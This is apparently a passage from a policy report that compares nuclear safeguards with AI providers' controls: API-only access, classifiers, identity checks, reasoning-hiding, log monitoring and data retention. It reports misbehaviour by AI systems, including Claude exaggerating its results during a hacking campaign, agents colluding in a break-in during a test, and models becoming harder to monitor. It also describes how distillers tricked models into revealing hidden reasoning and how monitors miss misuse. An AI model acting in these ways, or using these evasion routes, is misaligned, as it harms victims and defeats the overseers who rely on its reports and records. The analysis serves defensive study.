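Older experience also suggests that retrofitted monitoring can cost more and work less well than monitoring included in the original design. In the 1980s the IAEA decided it could install unattended monitoring wherever the savings on inspections would repay the cost within three years. Mayhew cites former agency officials who recalled that installing the systems was costly and slow, affected operators considerably, and involved compromises that made safeguards less effective.

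In 2023, Westinghouse, an American reactor company, assessed how safeguards could affect the business case for a new reactor. The drawbacks it listed were higher capital and operating costs, extra design work with possible delays, and more uncertainty about the price and launch date. The one benefit it listed was access to customers in countries where safeguards are compulsory. The company concluded that safeguards by design was worthwhile overall for its eVinci microreactor. This is useful evidence that a vendor can see a commercial reason to cooperate, but it is one company's judgement of its own product, which it had not yet built.

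None of this evidence is a measured comparison, because nobody has built the same plant both with and without early safeguards planning. Tokai and Rokkasho are too different to provide one, since Rokkasho's planned capacity is eight times as large and its technology is newer. Early design seems very likely to save money on brackets and cables, but how much it saves across a whole plant is unknown.

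J-MOX, a fuel factory that JNFL is building next to Rokkasho, shows both the benefits of starting early and a drawback that advocates of an early start seldom mention. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes how the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL set up a joint technical committee in 2006 to apply what they had learned at Rokkasho. The committee reviews the plans and test results for shared equipment before the next stage of work begins. The partners also use three-dimensional models to choose where to put instruments in rooms that have not been built yet.

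Construction began in 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and resumed on the main process building only in September 2022. The IAEA had based its original budget on a plant that would start in 2012. It then had to allow for a decade of inflation and the risk that delivered equipment would deteriorate in storage and software would be out of date before the plant opened. Cameras are less of a problem because the agency can send them to other sites. An early start works best for features that age slowly, such as room layouts and cable routes, while electronics can be left until later.

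The partners did not follow all the advice from Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson had strongly recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible, and that plants rely less on cameras. J-MOX is nevertheless due to have more than 50 cameras and a lot of shared equipment. Chew and colleagues emphasise limited resources. Standard components reduce the cost of sharing, but the IAEA still has to authenticate the shared data.

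### Mayhew's catch-22

Rokkasho had one operator, a committed government and years of attention from the IAEA. Developers of small and advanced reactors have much less support. In 2022 the IAEA counted more than 80 small reactor designs in 18 countries, many of them from private start-ups with no experience of safeguards. Mayhew argues that these developers face a catch-22, because each party that could put safeguards by design into practice looks to another to do it.

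The IAEA expects governments and industry to act, because it has too little money and too few staff to approach every developer, and approaching only some could look like favouritism. Governments hesitate for a similar reason and expect industry to act. Industry, if it thinks about safeguards at all, expects the IAEA to act. Some developers want the agency to endorse their designs to make them easier to sell, but it cannot endorse reactors. Meanwhile, the designs advance and changes become more expensive.

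The law allows this because the state's duty to supply design information does not extend to designers and vendors, as Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues point out in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design*. The gap is widest when a company in a nuclear-weapon state plans to export a reactor with fuel already sealed inside. The exporting state does not have to let the IAEA verify the fuel before it leaves, and although the importing state must accept safeguards, inspectors may have no easy way to see what is inside the reactor once it arrives.

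Mayhew says that most developers of advanced reactors either do not know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them, but offers no survey to support this. The explanation of why so little happens is more convincing, though "catch-22" makes the problem sound harder than it is. Nothing prevents a government from acting first, as Mayhew's comparison with reactor safety suggests. The US Department of Energy built safety into its design process between 2005 and 2008, and a later American study credited senior managers who were determined not to let the effort fail. Safeguards by design had no comparable backing, and in 2024 Mayhew knew of no state that required it for a licence.

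Some regulators and vendors have shown interest in safeguards by design. The Belgian regulator FANC (2022) warned in a joint white paper with its Finnish counterpart STUK that adding safeguards to a finished design limits the options and wastes chances to serve safety and security at the same time. For instance, having fewer routes along which nuclear material can move makes it harder for thieves to steal the material and for a state to divert it. GE Vernova, an American vendor, covers safeguards by design in documents on its small reactor for the United Kingdom. Since the United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state, this suggests that the practice can spread beyond the countries where safeguards are compulsory.

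The IAEA has responded mainly by trying to reach more people. Madden, in *Viewpoint*, announced an evening for industry and a training day for engineers, designers and project managers at the agency's safeguards symposium in November 2026, with safeguards by design as a central focus. The head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, supported the event and urged professionals across the sector to understand safeguards. An open event lets the agency speak to many developers without favouring any of them, which addresses part of the problem Mayhew raised. It does not address developers who know about safeguards and decide to leave them until later. The agency's head of safeguards also described the operating environment as more financially strained than ever, so developers are unlikely to get much more individual help.

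### North Korea breaks the seals

Japan's government wants inspections at Rokkasho and J-MOX to succeed. North Korea shows what the same kinds of equipment can do when a government stops cooperating.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors used seals and cameras to monitor the freeze and about 8,000 stored spent fuel rods. The freeze held for eight years. In December 2002, after the United States accused it of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003.

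Until North Korea removed it, the monitoring equipment provided good evidence that the spent fuel had not been moved. Its removal was a clear warning, and it came while the plutonium was still in the fuel, so governments had time to respond. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. By then the country had separated the plutonium from the rods.

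Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown. In April 2009 North Korea told them to remove their seals, switch off their cameras and leave, and it carried out a second nuclear test the following month. Since then the IAEA has had to rely largely on satellite images and other outside information. Images can show warm water leaving a reactor or vehicles arriving at a building, but not how much plutonium a plant has separated. The seals at Yongbyon had also never covered the enrichment programme, which North Korea had not declared.

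### Iran keeps the recordings

Iran withdrew its cooperation more gradually. Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, it had accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring, although ordinary inspections continued.

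A temporary arrangement left the cameras running, but Iran kept the recordings and would release them only if sanctions were lifted. Inspectors could therefore learn nothing from the cameras even when they worked perfectly. The cameras were also vulnerable to attack. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one camera and badly damaged another. When Iran later showed inspectors the remains, the recording from the destroyed camera was missing.

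In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by having 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment removed. Around 40 cameras stayed in place under the ordinary safeguards agreement, and inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium. In January 2023, when Iran was withholding much of the remote monitoring data, inspectors made an unannounced visit to the Fordow plant and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that Iran had declared.

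The IAEA told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and their main parts, and that it would not be able to restore it. Even if Iran handed over every recording it held, the recordings would not cover the period when no cameras were running in the workshops. Iran could equip an undeclared plant with centrifuges the IAEA has not counted.

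The IAEA could account for Iran's declared enriched uranium until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran suspended cooperation in early July and the inspectors left. They later returned to some sites that had not been attacked, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections.

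In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed sites and that verification there was long overdue. Its Board called on Iran to account for the uranium without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

This second loss is easier to repair than the first, at least in principle. If inspectors regained access, they could measure the uranium Iran showed them and compare it with their last figures. They would have to allow for material destroyed or buried in the attacks, and they could not tell from a shortfall alone where the rest had gone. They could not make the same comparison for the centrifuges because they have no complete earlier count.

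## What does offering a model only through an API prevent?

A company that offers an AI model only through an API controls the servers, so it can record a request, refuse it or close an account without anyone's permission. This puts it in a stronger position than the IAEA was in with Iran, which could remove the agency's cameras because it controlled the buildings they were in.

### One request, step by step

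Suppose a security firm's software sends code to a hosted model and asks for flaws that an intruder could exploit. The request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the firm's account. The provider checks the key before the model runs. It can turn away unknown accounts, customers in countries it does not serve, and people who have not proved who they are. It can also cancel a key at any time.

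An API key identifies an account but not the person using it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) criminals who stole a key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A rate limit caps how much one account can request in a given time. The provider can lower it for all customers or for a single one.

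The provider can then screen the input with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "probably an attack". It can block the request, and if criminals find a new trick, it can retrain the classifier without customers having to install anything. But a classifier can't always tell an attack from legitimate work, because the security firm and an intruder might send the same code with the same question. The provider therefore also needs to know something about the customer. Anthropic reached that conclusion about biology, where it expects to rely on information about accounts and institutions as well as on filters.

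The model generates its answer on the provider's servers. The provider decides which version of the model runs and what it has been trained to refuse, and can replace or retire that version later. Before the provider sends the answer, another classifier can check it for dangerous content or material the provider wants to keep private, and the provider can block or shorten it.

Once the customer has the answer, the provider can close the account but cannot recall the text. The customer can save it, publish it or use it to train another model.

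### What still works when nobody is watching

Offering a model only through an API prevents customers from downloading the weights, so they cannot copy the model or retrain it until it stops refusing requests. This would remain true if the provider switched off all its classifiers and stopped looking at its records, just as a fuel container that is hard to open stays hard to open when no one is watching it.

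The other protections that an API makes possible work only if the provider uses them. All requests pass through one point, so the provider can observe and refuse them, but it has to build classifiers, pay people to investigate and be willing to lose customers. Without that work, the main obstacle to a dangerous request would be the model's training to refuse, which determined users can sometimes get around by rewording what they ask.

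*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) similarly distinguishes two kinds of controls. "Use controls" govern who may use a model and for what, while "modification and reproduction controls" stop people from changing or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Structured access combines the two, so that people can use a model without having direct access to it or learning enough to recreate it.

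Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for offering it through an API, because users end up either unable to use the model at all or able to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model in 2019 without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot unless they found replacement code online, and those who found it had the complete chatbot.

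Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI approved users and sorted their planned uses into categories. It generally allowed keyword extraction, forbade spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It also wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots. But a provider can relax its rules as easily as tighten them, and in November 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

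### Identity checks and restricted models

Providers now ask for more proof of identity. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that organisations would have to verify themselves to use some of OpenAI's most advanced models through the API. OpenAI currently asks for an original government identity document and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. It may also check an organisation against business or tax records, and it can decline the application. Anthropic asks for identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access or using Claude from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

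OpenAI offers some abilities separately through Daybreak, a programme for people who need its models for cybersecurity. It has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individual applicants may need to verify their identity and use hardware security keys, small devices that make it harder for a thief to take over an account. Approved customers have to work through the organisation or workspace that OpenAI approved. This kind of approval could settle the question about the security firm in the example that the classifier could not.

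Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. By September 2026 it had seen no attempts to copy them through their answers, although rival companies were copying its public models on a huge scale. This would be expected if the restriction works, but Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Many customers want to change a model as well as use it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples so that it learns something specific, such as a company's house style. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads the examples, the provider does the training, and the customer uses the altered model through the API without holding its weights.

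When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3 through its API. Shevlane suggested that developers could vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. A provider can reject the training examples, test the altered model before releasing it to the customer, and delete it if problems appear later. It can't do any of this when a customer trains a downloaded model.

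Hosted fine-tuning weakens the protection that comes from withholding the weights. The customer still cannot copy the model but can change how it behaves, and could train away its refusals. Ordinary API access prevents modification without any action by the provider, but with hosted fine-tuning the provider has to check the training examples or the resulting model.

Shevlane proposes a similar arrangement for research into how models work internally. An outside researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. The researcher would depend on the developer to run the program faithfully.

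### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a hosted model without having its weights. It can send the model a great many questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a way around the limits of API-only access when an outsider does it secretly and against the provider's terms.

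In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had accused seven companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the five companies whose campaigns it quantified, along with daily averages calculated from those figures.

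| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Rate limits do little against distillation spread across many accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That is a lot for a person but not for software that calls a model all day. In a separate case, CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of four each, which is too few for any workable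 per-account limit to stop.

Closing accounts one at a time does not help much either. Just Security notes that after Anthropic banned the accounts it found in the earlier campaigns, others replaced them within hours. When Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. Providers therefore analyse records to try to link accounts to the organisation behind them. When a company buys transcripts from resellers who saved other people's conversations, there may be no suspicious request to refuse. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought some of its Claude transcripts this way.

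These are accusations by companies against their competitors, so they deserve some caution. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of the July campaign but published no technical evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning from three American security agencies, names five of the seven companies Anthropic accused and adds StepFun. Its details are not always reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1, but R1 came out months earlier. Still, the American government and the two providers broadly agree that the copying is real and very large.

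### Hiding the model's reasoning

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because it shows another model how to work through a problem. Providers now hide most of this reasoning. Anthropic sends customers a summary and a coded reference, which their software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

This arrangement could be bypassed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI did much the same with encrypted reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they got the model to reveal the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

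Both companies responded by tying the reasoning to its original conversation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes layered defences, from checks on single requests to investigations of whole campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of them. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether the model is leaking its reasoning into the instructions it sends to other software. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

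Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this figure measures the amount of reasoning extracted, which is now 10 to 100 times lower than before.

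These are big improvements, but a low success rate can be misleading when the attacker can try many techniques and reuse the ones that work. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger attack. If only 0.2 per cent of 12,000 techniques succeeded, the attacker would still have 24 that worked until the provider blocked them. Distillers can also train on the final answers, which the provider has to send to sell the service.

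Hiding the model's reasoning disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, is going wrong. With less of it visible, a harmful process may run longer before anyone notices. Leaving plutonium highly radioactive involves a similar trade-off.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they learn less. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

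Distillation removes much of the benefit of hosting. The provider's classifiers and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't cover the copy, and the copy's owner decides what it will refuse. Anthropic also found in its own research that a distilled model could help someone gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

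Strong screening at one company can send distillers elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to a competitor's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

### Stealing the weights

Theft of the weights would be worse for the provider than distillation. A distiller needs millions of requests and a training run to get an imitation, while a thief gets the model itself and can retrain it, and the provider cannot take it back. Shevlane therefore lists strong cybersecurity among the controls on modification and reproduction. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most operations by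 the most capable states.

The size of a large model's file makes it harder to steal over a network. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the provider limits the data leaving its servers to 10 million bits a second, copying takes about nine days, and somebody has a much better chance of noticing. Written answers are small enough to fit easily within that limit. The limit would not stop an employee who can carry a disk out of the building, so the provider also has to restrict who can reach the weights and the machines that hold them.

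### Open-weight models a few months behind

Even a provider that suffered no theft or distillation would control a dangerous ability only until somebody published an open-weight model with the same ability. Estimates of how long that takes vary with the test:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
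| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, based its general estimate on an index that combines many tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British institute's figure. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a larger gap where the test data were private. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. All the estimates are ten months or less.

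Distillation may be shortening the lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had been copying American models' hacking skills into GLM-5.3 before releasing it. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of the score came from copying rather than Zhipu's own research.

A delay of a few months can still be useful, though much less so if nobody uses it to prepare. If a new hosted model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the provider can give approved defenders access first, and they can repair some of the flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model.

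### The case for publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights gives up both the protection against modification and the single point where a provider can refuse requests. Supporters of open weights think the benefits are worth the loss. Researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model without asking its developer, and can repeat an experiment years later, when a provider may have retired a hosted model. Small companies can adapt the model to their own needs, and people in countries that American providers do not serve can use it.

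Privacy is another reason to run a model on one's own computer. Anthropic's account of distillation inadvertently shows how much a provider can learn from customers' requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database, a Chinese technology company's plans and surveillance records of a person in Chengdu. None of these customers had chosen to share anything with Anthropic. If they had run open-weight models on their own machines, neither Anthropic nor the other two companies would have received the data.

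Shevlane takes most seriously the objection that hosting concentrates power. A company with a commercial interest decides who may use the technology and for what, and may not have to explain its decisions. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights lets users do as they like but gives nobody a say in the rules for everyone else. Publication also doesn't necessarily benefit the weak most, since being able to download AI surveillance software for free doesn't enable an employee to use it on the boss.

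That reply answers the claim that openness automatically spreads power, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to providers. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. A shared platform could also host models for universities and small developers that cannot afford to run their own, and outside experts could help decide who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic still write their own terms for identity checks and restricted models, within the law.

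The strength of each side's argument depends on the model. Hosting helps most when a model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model yet has. Once people can download one with the same ability, refusing a request mainly inconveniences honest customers, because anyone determined to do harm can use the download instead.

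## What do logs and usage monitoring reveal?

A provider can search its records of customers' requests and the model's answers for misuse it did not recognise at the time, much as inspectors review camera recordings from a nuclear plant. Its findings depend largely on how long it keeps the records and how well it searches them.

### What a log contains and who can read it

A log entry for an ordinary request records the account, the time and the model, and may include the full prompt and answer. OpenAI also stores information derived from the text, such as classifier results.

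An AI agent leaves a longer record, because it may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its billing software. The agent's last message might be only "The fault is fixed", but the full transcript could also show each file the agent opened, each command it ran and what the computer returned. If the agent had tried to read a file of passwords unrelated to billing, only the transcript would show it.

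Providers usually delete ordinary API records after about a month but keep some other records much longer. The periods below come from OpenAI's documentation and three Anthropic policy pages: *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, *Data retention policy* and *API and data retention*.

| Record | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: prompts and answers in its abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
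| OpenAI: stored data from agents it hosts | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic: prompts and answers sent through the API | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: prompts and answers that its classifiers flag as breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: classifier scores for flagged prompts | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic: business customers' agent sessions on their own machines | 6 years |
| Anthropic: business customers' agent sessions in the cloud | No default limit |

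The two-year and seven-year periods come from the terms for Claude's Slack app. Both companies can keep API records longer if the law requires it or if they need them to deal with misuse.

No one reads most of the logged text. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that, by default, its staff cannot read the conversations it retains from business customers using its most capable models. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a separate log, which reviewers cannot alter, records the access. OpenAI gives businesses and universities access to logs from their own ChatGPT workspaces, so an employer may notice misuse before OpenAI does.

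### How providers search millions of conversations

The classifiers that screen incoming requests mostly judge one exchange at a time. A provider has to compare exchanges to find patterns across them, but no team of people could read millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to make these comparisons with its own models.

Clio first has a Claude model write a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to descriptions with similar meanings, and uses the numbers to group the descriptions into clusters. A model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to one particular kind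 of writing. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the models leave private details out of their summaries, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, the company drops the last two protections because it needs to trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

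One of these searches found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but by looking at them together, investigators found a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, when it released a Claude model that could operate a computer, because it did not know what kinds of misuse to expect.

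Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the classifiers. A Claude model scored how concerning each conversation was, and they compared these scores with the classifiers' flags. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the classifiers had also flagged job applications, harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged only 60 per cent of conversations. Disagreements show where to look for mistakes, but because the concern scores were also a model's judgement, either the score or the flag could be wrong.

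Investigators can trace a suspicious cluster to accounts, then check how quickly each account sends requests, what classifiers have flagged before and whether other accounts behave the same way. Anthropic says later investigations combined Clio and the classifiers with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries.

People make the final decision, at least where Clio is involved, since Anthropic does not close accounts because of a cluster alone. Its investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public information among its sources of leads, so investigations do not always start from the logs.

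### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous conversations are rare, so even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

True alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms = (10,000,000 − 100) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are true = 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

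If the provider closed an account at every alarm, it would punish about a hundred honest customers for each harmful one. Even a classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations would barely change that ratio. For half of the alarms to be true, the provider would have to cut the false-flag rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

A second check is a more practical solution. The first classifier has to use little compute because it runs on every conversation, but it passes on only about 0.1 per cent of them, so the provider can have a slower and more capable model read those in full. If this second model keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, about 94 true alarms and 100 false ones remain.

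This assumes that the second model seldom repeats the first one's mistakes. But both may wrongly flag a question about network security as an attack, so the last row of the table assumes that the second model dismisses only 80 per cent of the false alarms. The hours are the time human reviewers would need at five minutes per conversation.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Hours of human review |
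|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 840 |
| Second model, mostly different mistakes | 94 | 100 | 48% | 16 |
| Second model, many of the same mistakes | 94 | 2,000 | 4% | 175 |

The second stage also loses about five of the harmful conversations that the first caught. Inspectors who adjust the alarm level for missing plutonium face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

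Looking at whole accounts can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags. If false flags fall at random, the chance that an honest account gets three is about:

120 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.00000012

There are 120 ways to choose three conversations out of ten. Across a million accounts, the provider would expect 0.12 false alarms. If ten accounts had sent all the harmful conversations, every one of those accounts would almost certainly stand out.

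Some users are more likely than others to draw false flags, though. A security engineer who asks about software flaws all day may set off the classifier repeatedly, so a person still needs to review accounts with many flags. Counting flags also won't identify someone who asks a single dangerous question. Clio has the same weakness because one conversation does not form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

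### Misuse that providers have caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, at times making several requests a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

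Each task Claude received looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified the organisations affected. They could not trust everything in the transcripts, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work.

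Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it went unnoticed. The investigators could see only what the group did with Claude. If the group also used other companies' models, those companies would have to find the evidence in their own logs.

By September 2026 many more groups were working this way. Anthropic's report that month covered operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud and surveillance to weapons development. The table compares three of the hacking cases with the 2025 campaign.

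| Operation | Scale | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, detected September 2025 | About 30 targets | No start date; ten days to investigate |
| Russian espionage, reported September 2026 | More than 20 organisations; over 300,000 identity records taken from one of them | No start or detection date |
| Criminals using a stolen API key, reported September 2026 | Several organisations attacked | Key in use for about three weeks |
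| Criminals stealing login tokens, reported September 2026 | Over 40 companies' accounts | About 34 hours for the theft; no detection date |

The three weeks are the closest thing to a published delay, although Anthropic may have noticed the stolen key sooner. Several of the attacks were much faster. In one, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

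Nuclear inspectors have at least a week before a state could make even plutonium metal into weapon parts, but a hacker with an AI agent may need only an afternoon to carry out an attack. Searching a month of logs can expose the hacker, help the victims and prevent the next attack, but it will often be too late to stop the first one. Only checks that run while the model is working could stop that attack. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic said it was developing earlier detection for this kind of attack.

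Agents can also do harm that no user asked for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another during a security test and taken part in breaking into another company's systems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning.

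The published cases don't show how much misuse the providers missed, because a company can report only what it has found. Anthropic also describes its cases as the most notable, not typical. Its September report includes no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation. Anthropic says safeguards make those models much less useful to hackers, which probably explains part of this. But its data rules for Fable 5 took effect only in June 2026, so there was little time for misuse of that model to happen and be detected.

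Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would not settle the question either. In the example above, one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one, even if the classifier had missed every harmful one. A provider can plant test conversations and count how many its system catches, but this mainly shows how well the system detects the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

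### Contracts that let the provider keep nothing

Some businesses do not want their AI provider to keep their data. A law firm or hospital, for example, may have promised its clients that nobody else will hold their records. Providers therefore offer zero data retention, which means they store neither the customer's requests nor the answers.

Under zero data retention, the provider can still run its classifiers while a request passes through. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. A campaign like the one in 2025, in which each task looked legitimate by itself, would be much harder to detect this way. Clio does not cover customers with zero retention.

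Even zero retention has exceptions. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so the company keeps images that its classifier flags for a person to review. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read the conversations its classifiers flag.

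In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models. It now keeps these models' prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic said its systems can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Customers could keep their existing terms for older models.

Many customers objected to Anthropic's approach to data retention, especially in regulated industries. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described it as a way to compete with Anthropic for these customers. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Until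 that system is ready, eligible customers can use the public Fable models with zero data retention.

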